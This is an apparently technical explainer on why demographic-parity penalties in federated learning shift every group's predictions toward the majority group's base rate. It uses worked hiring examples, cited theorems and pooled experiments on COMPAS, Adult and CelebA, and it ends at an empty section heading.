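# Why a fairness-regularised global model can shift predictions toward the majority group in heterogeneous federated learning

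## Federated training and fairness penalties

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately and do not pool. For example, a company with five branches might want a single model to screen job applicants. The model learns from every branch's applicant records without any record leaving its branch. Most applicants are men at one branch and women at the other four. To keep the model's decisions from depending on sex, the company adds a term to the training that penalises such dependence. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a company of this kind to introduce a problem with the penalty. It tends to pull everyone's predictions toward the rate that suits the majority group, and the branch with the opposite mix of applicants loses accuracy.

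The branches are the clients of this federation, and the one classifier they all use is the global model. Sex is the sensitive attribute. The majority group is the one with more than half of the training weight across the whole federation (women, if the five branches are of similar size). A minority client is one whose largest group is not the majority group, which here is the branch full of men. The word "minority" does not refer to social disadvantage.

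### A round of federated averaging

Clients can be phones or institutions. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, note that work on fairness between demographic groups mostly concerns institutions, such as banks and hospitals, that build models for the populations they serve. The basic algorithm is the same for both. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it at Google under the name federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training goes in rounds:

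1. The server sends the current model's parameters to some or all of the clients.
2. Each client trains the model further on its own records by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps so as to lower the loss (a number that measures how wrong the predictions are).
3. Each client sends its changed parameters back. The records stay where they are.
4. The server takes a weighted average of the returned parameters. That average is the new global model, and the next round starts from it.

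Averaging two neural networks parameter by parameter does not generally produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own sample of 600 images. The average of a pair performed badly if the two networks had started from different random parameters, but if they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg therefore starts every round by giving all clients the same model.

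In the simplest version each client takes a single step on all of its data. Write $w$ for the parameters, $g_k$ for the gradient of client $k$'s loss, $\alpha$ for the step size and $p_k$ for the client's weight, with the weights adding up to one. The server's average is then

$$\sum_k p_k\,(w - \alpha g_k) \;=\; w - \alpha \sum_k p_k\, g_k ,$$

which is exactly one step of gradient descent on the weighted average of the clients' losses. With several local steps per round the equality is only approximate, but the weighted average loss is still what FedAvg tries to minimise.

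The weights $p_k$ can be set in two ways. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its number of records, while Lei and colleagues, in *pFedFair*, give each of $m$ clients the same weight, $1/m$. The choice can decide which group is the majority. Suppose one branch has 8,000 applicants, 70% of them men, and two others have 1,000 each, 70% of them women. Weighting by records gives men 62% of the training weight, whereas weighting clients equally gives women 57% and makes the big branch the minority client. The choice makes no difference in the *pFedFair* experiments on census and criminal-justice data, where every client within a dataset has the same number of training records.

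### How clients differ

McMahan and colleagues already assumed that no client's data would represent the whole. Taik and colleagues list size, labels, features and demographic composition as ways local datasets can differ. For the hiring company, a difference in features could mean that one branch recruits engineers and another sales staff. A difference in labels could mean that two branches judge the same application differently. A difference in composition means only that the share of men and women varies between branches.

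Differences in group shares between clients are enough to shift predictions toward the majority group, even if everything else is equal, and are the main concern below. The theory in *pFedFair* accordingly assumes that an applicant with given features and a given sex has the same chance of a positive label at every client.

Unequal group shares do affect a branch's overall share of positive labels, though. The base rate of a group is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Suppose the company's records mark 40% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants as suitable at every branch. A branch where 80% of applicants are men then has 36% positive labels overall, and a branch where 80% are women has 24%. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the branches use different standards, although only their mix of applicants differs.

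### Parity and equalized odds

The positive rate of a group is the share of its members that the classifier predicts to be positive; the remainder is the negative prediction rate. Demographic parity is the requirement that every group has the same positive rate. With $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $S$ for the sensitive attribute, it reads

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 0) \;=\; P(\hat Y = 1 \mid S = 1),$$

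and the absolute difference between the two sides is the parity gap.

This definition does not use the true label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, regard that as a serious flaw for two reasons. A classifier can satisfy parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match, which can easily happen when one group supplies little training data. Parity also rules out a perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. A model that predicted every applicant's label correctly would accept 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a parity gap of 0.20.

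Equalized odds, an alternative to demographic parity, compares only people with the same true label. Men and women must have the same chance of a positive prediction among suitable applicants, and also among unsuitable ones. A perfect classifier meets this condition. Most results about the shift toward the majority group concern demographic parity and do not extend to equalized odds without further argument.

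In a federation, the criterion must also specify whose data it applies to. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local fairness, measured on one client's data, from global fairness, measured on all clients' data combined. At the hiring company, local parity means that men and women have equal positive rates within a branch, and global parity means that they do across the whole company. When clients differ, neither guarantees the other.

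An attribute-aware classifier takes the sensitive attribute, such as an applicant's sex, as an input and can apply different thresholds to men and women. An attribute-blind classifier uses only the other features. A fairness penalty is added because leaving out the attribute does not by itself produce parity. The other features often allow a good guess at it, which Hardt and colleagues call redundant encoding.

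### The penalised objective

The usual method adds a fairness penalty to the loss that training minimises:

$$\min_f \;\; \sum_k p_k\, L_k(f) \;+\; \lambda\, \rho(\hat Y, S).$$

$L_k$ is the average loss of classifier $f$ on client $k$'s records. $\rho$ measures how strongly predictions depend on the sensitive attribute, and it is zero when they are independent of it. It can be the parity gap itself or a general statistical measure of dependence, such as correlation or mutual information. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the loss. When $\lambda$ is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy, and increasing $\lambda$ trades more error for less dependence. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) uses an objective of this form, with clients weighted by their number of records.

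As written, $\rho$ depends on every client's data, and the server usually cannot see anyone's sex or race. Commonly, each client instead computes the penalty on its own records, so that the federation minimises $\sum_k p_k\,[L_k + \lambda \rho_k]$. The single-step algebra still works, with $g_k$ now the gradient of loss plus penalty. However, an average of client penalties pushes toward local parity rather than the global parity that a penalty on the pooled data would promote.

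A group's positive rate also poses a problem for gradient descent. It depends on the number of scores above a threshold, so it stays flat until a score crosses the threshold and then jumps, leaving no slope to follow. Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, replace each score with a narrow bell curve centred on it and measure the area under the curves above the threshold, which changes smoothly with the model's parameters. With this technique, kernel density estimation (KDE), each client can compute the gap and its gradient locally, and FedAvg can average the results. Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, call the combination FedKDE, and *pFedFair* calls the same idea FedAvg+KDE.

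The width of the bell curves has little effect on the estimated positive rate. In a test by Cho and colleagues on 10,000 random draws, a hundredfold change in width moved the estimate only from 0.506 to 0.509, against a true value of 0.5. The number of people in each group is probably a bigger concern. In the *pFedFair* split of the criminal-justice data, some of the local positive rates are estimated from 100 training records.

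### Reading the reported gaps

Papers in this area call the parity gap the "difference of demographic parity", or DDP, but their formulas do not all agree. *pFedFair* sums the absolute difference between the groups over both possible predictions. For yes/no labels this gives twice the gap, because a group with 10 points more positive predictions has 10 points fewer negative ones. The 2024 formula of Lei and colleagues compares each group with the overall rate and sums over groups and labels, which also gives twice the gap when there are two groups. Cho and colleagues sum over groups only, which gives the gap itself.

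The reported DDP values mostly follow the simpler definition, the plain gap between group rates. In the 2024 paper, a neural network trained on census data without a penalty has negative prediction rates of 92.3% and 74.0% and a DDP of 0.183, which is the difference between the two rates. Ten of the twelve rows in the same table fit this definition. The other two, both for logistic regression without a penalty, match neither the gap nor twice the gap. *pFedFair* does not report group rates alongside its DDP values, so they cannot be checked this way. It seems reasonable to read reported DDP values as plain gaps and to account for the factor of two when comparing them with a theoretical bound.

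### The data behind the experiments

Four sources of data recur. *FedFACT* (2025) describes the first three:

- Adult holds more than 45,000 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.
- CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with 40 yes/no annotations each, any of which can serve as label or sensitive attribute.
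- The American Community Survey is a large US census survey, which the folktables software library turns into prediction tasks on subjects such as income; *FedCF* (2025) calls these datasets widely used in fairness research.

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness in federated learning and found that those on group fairness typically split Adult, COMPAS or CelebA into artificial clients, while a few used the American Community Survey. Of these datasets, only the American Community Survey has natural clients. *When the Server Steps In* (2026), for example, divides census data by geography into 51 clients, the 50 states and Puerto Rico.

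When researchers construct a federation for an experiment, they choose which group is the majority. In the *pFedFair* experiments on the Adult dataset, one client has 2,000 men and 400 women and four clients have the reverse, so women make up 70% of the training data. The 2024 experiments by Lei, Gohari and Farnia use the same dataset with one mostly female client and three mostly male ones, so men make up 65%. Such splits are useful for isolating a mechanism, but they don't show how often real federations have similar splits.

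### Wrong predictions and unfavourable ones

When base rates differ, parity forces some wrong predictions, but a wrong prediction is not always bad for the person who receives it. In the earlier example, the company's records mark 40% of men and 20% of women as suitable. If the classifier accepts 40% of each group, at least 20 of every 100 women receive a wrong prediction. When accuracy is as high as possible, all of these errors favour the women, because the model accepts applicants whom the records mark as unsuitable. If it accepts 20% of each group instead, it rejects at least 20 suitable applicants among every 100 men.

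Accuracy does not distinguish between these two outcomes. Whether a group gets fewer favourable decisions depends on its positive rate and on what a positive label means. In hiring, a positive label is the favourable outcome. In COMPAS, it is a prediction that the defendant will reoffend, so a rise in the negative prediction rate benefits the group concerned. In the *pFedFair* experiments on CelebA, the label is whether the person is smiling, and neither value is more favourable than the other.

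The two harms can also affect different parties. Taik and colleagues point out that in a federation of banks or hospitals, institutions run the clients, while the decisions affect their customers. Under the penalty, the model could become much less accurate for a branch of the hiring company while that branch's applicants, as a group, receive more offers than before.

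## How a parity penalty moves every group to the majority's rate

When base rates differ, a company can reach demographic parity by raising one group's positive rate, lowering the other's, or moving both. Training also minimises total errors, and a given error rate produces more errors in a large group than in a small one, so training tends to move the smaller group's rate more. This happens even without federation, when a single organisation holds all the data.

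The shift toward the majority's rate is easy to derive under two assumptions. First, the features and the sensitive attribute together determine the label, so some classifier could predict every label correctly. Second, the classifier is attribute-aware, meaning it takes the sensitive attribute as an input. The effect can be weaker when the features and the attribute leave the label uncertain.

### The least error at a common rate

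Suppose every group must have the same positive rate $q$, and write $b_s$ for the base rate of group $s$. As in the earlier hiring example, the classifier must accept unsuitable people if $q$ is above $b_s$ and reject suitable ones if it is below. The group's error rate is therefore at least $|q - b_s|$, and a classifier that can predict every label correctly can get it down to exactly that. With $\pi_s$ for the group's share of the data, the least possible error overall is

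$$E(q) \;=\; \sum_s \pi_s\,|q - b_s| .$$

Take 1,000 job applicants, 800 men and 200 women, and suppose that the company's records mark 30% of the men and 10% of the women as suitable. The common rate could be the men's base rate, the women's, or something in between:

| Common positive rate | Wrong decisions about men | Wrong decisions about women | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 40 | 0.04 |
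| 0.26 | 32 | 32 | 0.064 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 160 | 0 | 0.16 |

Giving everyone the men's rate causes the fewest errors, 40, all in predictions for women. Using 0.26, the base rate of all 1,000 applicants together, causes 64. The midpoint between the two groups' rates causes 100, and the women's rate causes 160.

### What parity costs the two groups together

In every row of the table, the error rates of the two groups add up to 20 percentage points. At a common rate of 0.30 the men have an error rate of 0% and the women 20%, at 0.26 the split is 4% and 16%, and at 0.20 it is 10% each. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that no classifier can do better. If it satisfies demographic parity, then

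$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |b_0 - b_1| ,$$

where $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ are the error rates within the two groups.

A group's error rate is at least the distance between its positive rate and its base rate. Under parity both groups have the same positive rate, so the two distances add up to at least the difference between the base rates. The sum of the error rates is therefore at least $|b_0 - b_1|$, and at least one group must have an error rate of half that difference or more. This argument needs neither of the assumptions above, so it also holds for attribute-blind classifiers and for uncertain labels. If the classifier leaves a parity gap of $\Delta$, the sum of the error rates is still at least $|b_0 - b_1| - \Delta$. Hardt and colleagues had warned that parity could cause a substantial loss of utility, and the inequality sets a minimum for that loss.

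This bound does not depend on the groups' shares. Parity sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, but when training minimises total error, the shares determine which group has the higher rate. Zhao and Gordon point out that the smaller group can therefore have a large error even when the overall error is small. In the example, the overall error is 4%, but the error rate among women is 20%.

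### Why the majority sets the rate

Raising the common rate $q$ by a tiny amount increases the error rate by that amount in every group whose base rate is at or below $q$, and reduces it by the same amount in every group whose base rate is above $q$. The total error therefore falls as long as the groups above $q$ hold more than half of the weight. The best common rate is the weighted median of the base rates, where neither the groups below nor the groups above hold more than half.

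If one group has more than half of the weight, the median is always that group's base rate, whatever the other groups' rates are. The majority therefore has more influence than its share of the weight. The women in the example would have a 20% weight in an average of the base rates, but they have no effect on the median. If 90% of the women were suitable instead of 10%, the best common rate would still be 0.30, and the classifier would reject 120 suitable women out of 200.

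When two groups are exactly equal in size, every common rate between their base rates gives the same total error, so parity and accuracy together do not determine which of these rates the model uses.

With three or more groups, the largest is guaranteed to set the common rate only if it holds more than half of the weight. Suppose three groups have shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and base rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The total error is 0.18 at a common rate of 0.1, 0.14 at 0.3 and 0.22 at 0.5. Training would settle at 0.3, the base rate of one of the smaller groups, because the largest group holds less than half of the weight and its base rate is the lowest of the three. Members of the largest group would then get positive predictions at three times their base rate.

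In the journal version of their paper, Zhao and Gordon (2022) treat a related problem for any number of groups. They use linear programming to find the distribution of predictions with the smallest summed distance from the groups' label distributions. For yes/no labels, a median of the groups' base rates solves this problem directly.

### How strong the penalty must be

So far parity has been a strict requirement. A penalty only makes the gap costly, so training could in principle stop at a partial correction. Consider the plain gap between the positive rates, multiplied by the coefficient $\lambda$. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind on the difference between the groups' mean predicted probabilities. In the hiring example, training would minimise

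$$0.8\,|q_m - 0.30| \;+\; 0.2\,|q_w - 0.10| \;+\; \lambda\,|q_m - q_w| ,$$

where $q_m$ and $q_w$ are the positive rates of men and women.

Without a penalty, each group keeps its own base rate and there are no errors. Raising the women's rate by one point causes two errors per 1,000 applicants, which adds 0.002 to the total error, and reduces the penalty by $0.01\lambda$. This lowers the sum of error and penalty only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.2, the women's share of the data. The same is true of every further point, so the women's rate stays at 0.10 when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and rises to 0.30 when $\lambda$ is above it.

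Lowering the men's rate by a point would narrow the gap by the same amount, but it would add 0.008 to the total error, four times as much as raising the women's rate by a point. Even a very large $\lambda$ leaves the men's rate where it was, because once the women's rate reaches 0.30 there is no gap left to penalise.

In general, the threshold equals the minority group's share of the data, so even a weak penalty can move a small group. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, any coefficient above 0.05 is enough. If the software computes DDP as twice the gap, the threshold is half as large.

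Real training usually minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of errors. A common choice is the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true label. If the log loss replaces the error count in the example and the penalty compares mean predicted probabilities, the women's mean starts to rise at the same coefficient, 0.2, but it rises gradually and reaches the men's mean at about 0.26. The men's mean again stays at 0.30.

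However, equal mean probabilities do not guarantee equal positive rates. The model can raise the women's mean with the smallest increase in loss by giving every unsuitable woman a probability of about 0.22. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company would still reject all of these women, and it would still accept 30% of men but only 10% of women. The kernel density penalty described earlier targets the decisions instead of the mean probabilities.

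A penalty of this kind also leaves errors that could be corrected without reducing accuracy for anyone. An attribute-aware classifier could correct all 40 wrong decisions about women without changing any decisions about men. The parity penalty is the only reason not to make these corrections. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, write that fairness penalties in general often produce models that could perform better for some group without performing worse for any other. They illustrate this with logistic regression on three samples of employment data from the American Community Survey. Their penalty is for individual fairness (roughly, that similar people should get similar predictions), so the illustration supports the general point but does not measure the effect of parity.

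### The theorem of Lei, Gohari and Farnia

The median argument gives the exact answer for yes/no labels and a common rate. Lei and colleagues proved a more general result in 2024, which allows any number of groups and labels and a small remaining gap. They consider the classifier with the lowest error rate among all those whose DDP is at most $\epsilon$:

$$\min_f \; P(\hat Y \neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{DDP}(\hat Y, S) \le \epsilon .$$

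The classifier may use the features and the sensitive attribute in any way, including at random, and these two together determine the true label. One group, $s_{\max}$, must hold more than half of the data. Theorem 1 then states that for every group $s$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\!\left(P_{\hat Y \mid S=s},\; P_{Y \mid S=s_{\max}}\right) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4\delta}\right)\epsilon .$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

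- $P_{\hat Y \mid S=s}$ is the distribution of predictions in group $s$.
- $P_{Y \mid S=s_{\max}}$ is the distribution of true labels in the majority group.
- TV is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. For yes/no labels, it is the difference between the positive rate of group $s$ and the majority's base rate.
- $\delta$ is the amount by which the majority's share exceeds one half, so a majority of 80% has $\delta = 0.3$.
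- $\epsilon$ is the largest DDP allowed. In this paper's formula, it is twice the parity gap when there are two groups and two labels.

Corollary 1 covers exact parity. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the predictions in every group have the same distribution as the majority's true labels.

The proof compares the best classifier with a rival that gives every group the majority's label distribution:

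1. A group's error rate is at least the total variation distance between its predictions and its true labels. For yes/no labels, this is the same $|q - b_s|$ as before.
2. The cap on DDP keeps every group's predictions within $\epsilon/2$ of the overall distribution of predictions. One can therefore pretend that all groups have this overall distribution, and the lower bound on the total error falls by at most $\epsilon/2$.
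3. The rival classifier has a DDP of zero, so the constraint permits it, and the best classifier cannot have a higher error. This is where the proof needs the features and attribute to determine the label. Otherwise the rival could not always reach the required distribution with the smallest possible number of errors.
4. Let $D$ be the distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the majority's label distribution. Being $D$ away from the majority's labels costs $(\tfrac12 + \delta)D$ in error compared with the rival. Being closer to the other groups' labels can save at most $(\tfrac12 - \delta)D$. The net cost is at least $2\delta D$, and the previous two steps limit it to $\epsilon/2$. Hence $D \le \epsilon/(4\delta)$.
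5. Each group's predictions are within $\epsilon/2$ of the overall distribution, which is itself within $\epsilon/(4\delta)$ of the majority's labels. Adding the two distances gives the bound.

The theorem's bound is much tighter when the majority is larger. With a parity gap of 0.02 between two groups, $\epsilon = 0.04$. For an 80% majority, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is $0.5 + 1/1.2 \approx 1.33$, so every group's positive rate must be within about 0.053 of the majority's base rate. For a 51% majority, the factor is $0.5 + 1/0.04 = 25.5$, and the permitted distance is 1.02. The theorem places no constraint on the rates in this case, because two positive rates cannot differ by more than 1.

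The guarantee is weak near 50% because the choice of rate barely changes the total error there. If men made up 51% of the applicants in the example, the men's rate would give a total error of 0.098 and the women's rate 0.102. Either rate, or any rate between them, would be within half a percentage point of the best accuracy. Small imperfections in training could then affect the classifier's rate more than which group is larger.

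For two groups and yes/no labels, however, the bound is much looser than necessary. If the allowed gap is 0.02 and the majority's base rate is 0.30, the best classifier leaves the majority at 0.30 and moves the other group to within 0.02 of that rate, whether the majority is 51% or 80% of the population. The bound is loose because it allows for more groups and labels, and because it adds up worst cases that need not occur together.

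Two limits of the theorem matter for the experiments. It applies to the rate of wrong predictions, and Lei and colleagues leave other losses, such as cross-entropy, to future work. It also uses DDP to measure dependence. Their results for other measures, such as mutual information, bound only an average over the groups.

### Experiments on pooled data

Lei and colleagues tested the prediction on COMPAS, Adult and CelebA without federation. They selected records so that one group made up 80% of both the training and test data. For COMPAS they used 2,500 training and 750 test records, with defendants classified as non-Caucasian in the majority. For Adult they used 15,000 training and 5,000 test records, with men in the majority. They trained neural networks and logistic regression models and recorded each group's negative prediction rate.

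The table lists results for two of the penalties. KDE is the kernel density method. RFI (Rényi fair inference) penalises the maximal correlation between prediction and attribute, which is the largest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce. Each cell gives the figure for the model without the penalty, then the figure with it.

| Dataset and model | Penalty | Accuracy | Negative rate, majority | Negative rate, minority |
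|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | KDE | 68.0% → 66.8% | 46.0% → 46.3% | 74.7% → 49.0% |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | RFI | 67.5% → 66.4% | 47.0% → 48.1% | 74.5% → 50.2% |
| Adult, neural network | KDE | 85.1% → 83.2% | 74.0% → 75.0% | 92.3% → 77.3% |
| Adult, logistic regression | RFI | 82.0% → 80.6% | 67.5% → 67.9% | 88.1% → 69.8% |

The paper's table labels the groups only as 0 and 1. In the Adult dataset, the group with more negative predictions must be the women, because Zhao and Gordon report that 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earn over $50,000.

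In all four comparisons, the minority group accounts for more than nine tenths of the movement. On COMPAS, the neural network's gap shrank by 26.0 points, with the minority's rate moving 25.7 points and the majority's 0.3. This split is very close to what the median argument predicts, even though real labels are not fully predictable and training does not minimise the error rate directly. The figures are single values reported without a spread over repeated runs, but the pattern holds across two datasets, two types of model and two penalties.

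In both datasets, however, the majority group also has the higher positive prediction rate. These four comparisons would therefore look the same if the penalties tended to raise the lower rate, whichever group it belonged to.

The CelebA experiment helps to separate the two explanations. The label was the celebrity's sex, with "female" as the negative value, and the sensitive attribute was hair colour. Lei and colleagues used 5,000 training and 2,000 test photographs, and 80% of the people in each set were blond. With a penalty on mutual information, the negative rate among people without blond hair, the minority group, rose from 57.3% to 98.8%, which means the model classified almost all of them as women. This time the minority's positive rate fell, so the penalty does not always push rates upwards.

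A variant of their training that reweights the groups provides further support. It brought both COMPAS groups to a negative rate of about 62%, roughly halfway between their original rates.

The simple theory predicts the direction of the shift better than it predicts the loss of accuracy. If the unpenalised COMPAS network had predicted every label correctly, the change in its rates would have lowered accuracy by at least 5.4 points. The actual loss was 1.2 points. On Adult, the same calculation gives 3.8 points, and the actual loss was 1.9. This is probably because the labels are uncertain. The unpenalised COMPAS network was wrong about 32% of defendants, and reversing a prediction that was almost as likely to be wrong as right lowers accuracy only slightly on average.

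The Adult results also lie slightly outside the theorem's bound. Under the theorem, the remaining gap of 0.023 would put every group within about 6 points of the men's true negative rate, which is 69.0% by Zhao and Gordon's figures, but the women's rate of 77.3% is 8 points away. The base rate may differ a little in Lei and colleagues' own sample, but the simplest explanation is that the theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly for census data. The experiments support the direction of the effect better than they support the formula.

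The paper describes overall accuracy on CelebA as almost unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the reported rates. If the unpenalised model classified 95% of the people without blond hair correctly, moving their negative rate from 57.3% to 98.8% would raise their error rate by at least 31 points. Accuracy on the whole test set would then fall by about 6 points unless the blond group improved.

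Zhao and Gordon ran a different kind of experiment on Adult, with the dataset's usual proportion of men (67.3%). They trained a classifier together with an adversary, a second network that tries to infer a person's sex from the classifier's internal features. The classifier's training penalised it when the adversary succeeded. From the total and combined errors in their results, one can work out the error rate of each group:

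| Weight of the adversarial term | Parity gap | Error rate, men | Error rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.028 | 23.6% | 12.4% |

With a weight of 5, the error rate rose by about 1.5 points for women, the smaller group, and by about 0.6 points for men. With a weight of 50, the parity gap hardly shrank any further, but both groups' error rates were over 4 points higher than in the model without an adversary. This method removes information about sex from the features rather than just equalising the predictions, so it can harm the majority in ways the simple derivation does not include. The two error rates also add up to far more than the minimum parity requires, mainly because the model made many errors even without the penalty.

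### Who gains and who loses

Group size determines which way the rates move, regardless of whom the move helps. On COMPAS, the KDE penalty raised the share of white defendants predicted to reoffend from 25.3% to 51.0%, while the share among other defendants barely changed, from 54.0% to 53.7%. If a court relied on these predictions, parity would make white defendants' prospects much worse, with almost no benefit to other defendants.

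On Adult, the share of women predicted to have a high income rose from 7.7% to 22.7%. A lender that used this prediction to approve loans would approve almost three times as many women and slightly fewer men. The predictions for women would also be less accurate. If 11.3% of the women have high incomes, at least 11 out of every 100 women must be wrongly predicted to have one. On CelebA, neither label is more favourable, so the harm is the errors themselves, which are mostly men classified as women.

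Changing the group sizes is enough to reverse who benefits. In the hiring example, 800 men and 200 women lead to a common rate of 0.30, and 40 women whom the records mark as unsuitable get job offers. With 200 men and 800 women and the same base rates, the common rate would be 0.10, and 40 suitable men would be rejected.

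## What makes the shift complete, partial or absent

Parity gives both groups exactly the majority's rate only if the features and the sensitive attribute together determine every label. In most applications they do not. Two applicants of the same sex with identical records can turn out differently, so a classifier can at best estimate the chance that an applicant is suitable. When labels are uncertain, the majority's predictions usually shift too, sometimes further than the minority's.

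### Group cutoffs under parity

Call the estimated chance of a positive label a person's score. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone whose score is above 0.5. To reach parity, it needs a different cutoff for each group. Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues, in the LoGoFair paper, describes the most accurate classifier for a federation under any combination of local and global fairness constraints. If global parity is the only constraint, it accepts a person with score $\eta$ from group $a$ at client $c$ when

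$$p_{a,c}\,(2\eta - 1) \;-\; \lambda\, a\, P(C=c \mid A=a) \;\ge\; 0 .$$

Here $a$ is $+1$ for the group with the higher positive rate and $-1$ for the other, $p_{a,c}$ is the share of all records that come from group $a$ at client $c$, and the constant $\lambda$ has whatever value makes the two positive rates equal. Since $p_{a,c}$ is the group's overall share $\pi_a$ times $P(C=c \mid A=a)$, the client-specific factor cancels. The condition becomes

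$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{a\,\lambda}{2\pi_a} ,$$

with the same two cutoffs at every client. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, use the same formula.

In the hiring example, with 800 men and 200 women, the men's cutoff rises by $\lambda/1.6$ and the women's falls by $\lambda/0.4$. The women's cutoff moves four times as far because a changed decision about a woman narrows the gap four times as much as one about a man. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) notes more generally that each group's shift depends on its size, because smaller shifts preserve accuracy.

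Xue and Yu also show that $\lambda$ never exceeds the smaller group's share. So with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, the men's cutoff can rise by at most 0.125, to 0.625, while the women's can fall to 0.

The constant $\lambda$ is also the coefficient of a penalty on the plain parity gap. Even when $\lambda$ is too small to close the gap, the cutoffs still move by this formula. A weak penalty therefore narrows the gap a little when labels are uncertain, whereas with certain labels the women's rate did not move until $\lambda$ reached 0.2.

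### When the common rate is the weighted mean

The change in a group's positive rate depends on how far its cutoff moves and on how many of its members have scores in between. Let $r_s$ be the positive rate of group $s$ without a penalty, and let $g_s$ be the density of its scores near the cutoff, meaning the share of the group per unit of score. If the density is constant over the range in question, moving the cutoff by $d$ changes the rate by $g_s d$. Setting the groups' new rates equal gives the common rate

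$$q \;=\; \frac{\sum_s (\pi_s/g_s)\, r_s}{\sum_s \pi_s/g_s} .$$

This formula follows from LoGoFair's cutoffs but is not a result in that paper. If all groups have the same density, it reduces to $\sum_s \pi_s r_s$, the share-weighted mean of the original rates. With original rates of 0.30 for men and 0.10 for women, the common rate is 0.26. The company rejects 32 men it would otherwise have accepted and accepts 32 more women.

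Suppose one percent of each group falls within every 0.01 of score. The men's cutoff then rises to 0.54 and the women's falls to 0.34, which adds 0.64 percentage points to the overall error rate. Giving everyone the men's rate would add 0.80 points, so the two solutions are almost equally accurate.

The weighted mean replaces the weighted median because the first changed decisions add almost no error. Rejecting a man with a score of 0.51 is wrong 51% of the time, compared with 49% for accepting him. Each further change adds more error, so the added error grows with the square of the distance a group moves. It equals $\pi_s (q - r_s)^2 / g_s$ for group $s$, and a weighted mean minimises the sum of these terms across groups. When the labels are certain, every changed decision adds a full error, so the added error grows in proportion to the distance and the weighted median minimises the total.

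Unequal densities can weaken the shift or strengthen it:

| Density of scores near the cutoff | Common rate |
|---|---|
| Women's four times the men's | 0.29 |
| Equal | 0.26 |
| Men's four times the women's | 0.20 |
| Men's eight times the women's | 0.17 |

In the last row, men, who make up 80% of applicants, move about twice as far as women. A large group can therefore move farther than a small one if it has many borderline members.

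At the opposite extreme, the labels are certain, so every score is 0 or 1 and nobody is near the cutoff. As $\lambda$ grows, the women's cutoff falls through a range that contains no scores and reaches 0 when $\lambda$ is 0.2. The men's cutoff is then 0.625, still below the score of every suitable man, so the men's rate does not change. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that scores do not concentrate at single values. When many people share a score, a cutoff accepts all of them or none, so the classifier has to choose among them at random to accept only some.

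With uncertain labels, the unpenalised positive rate can also differ from the base rate. If every woman had a score of 0.3, 30% of women would be suitable but the classifier would accept none. This may explain why, under the penalty, the women's positive rate on Adult ended 8 points below the men's base rate but only 3 points below the men's unpenalised positive rate of 26.0%.

*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) restates a theorem from earlier work for models that can use the sensitive attribute. For continuous predictions under squared loss, a person's best prediction under demographic parity is exactly the weighted average of what people at the same rank within each group would get without the parity constraint. The weights are the groups' shares of the data. If the median predicted salary without the constraint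 is 40,000 for men and 30,000 for women, and men make up 80% of the data, everyone at their group's median gets a prediction of 38,000 under parity.

### Mean or majority in the pooled experiments

Lei and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS and Adult allow a rough test. If densities were equal, the majority, with 80% of the data, should account for one fifth of the narrowing of the gap, even when the penalty only partly closes it. The table compares this prediction with the reported negative rates, in percentage points.

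| Dataset and model | Narrowing of the gap | Majority's predicted move | Majority's actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | 26.0 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 25.4 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Adult, neural network | 16.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 18.7 | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The majority moved toward the minority in all four cases, but by less than a third of the predicted amount. A difference in density alone would explain this only if the minority's scores near the cutoff were about 4 to 21 times as dense as the majority's, which seems unlikely for all four models. A more likely explanation is that the trained models differ from the ideal classifier in the formula, since gradient descent minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. In these experiments, at least, the shift was closer to complete than the equal-density calculation predicts.

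### Random labels in the theorem of Lei and colleagues

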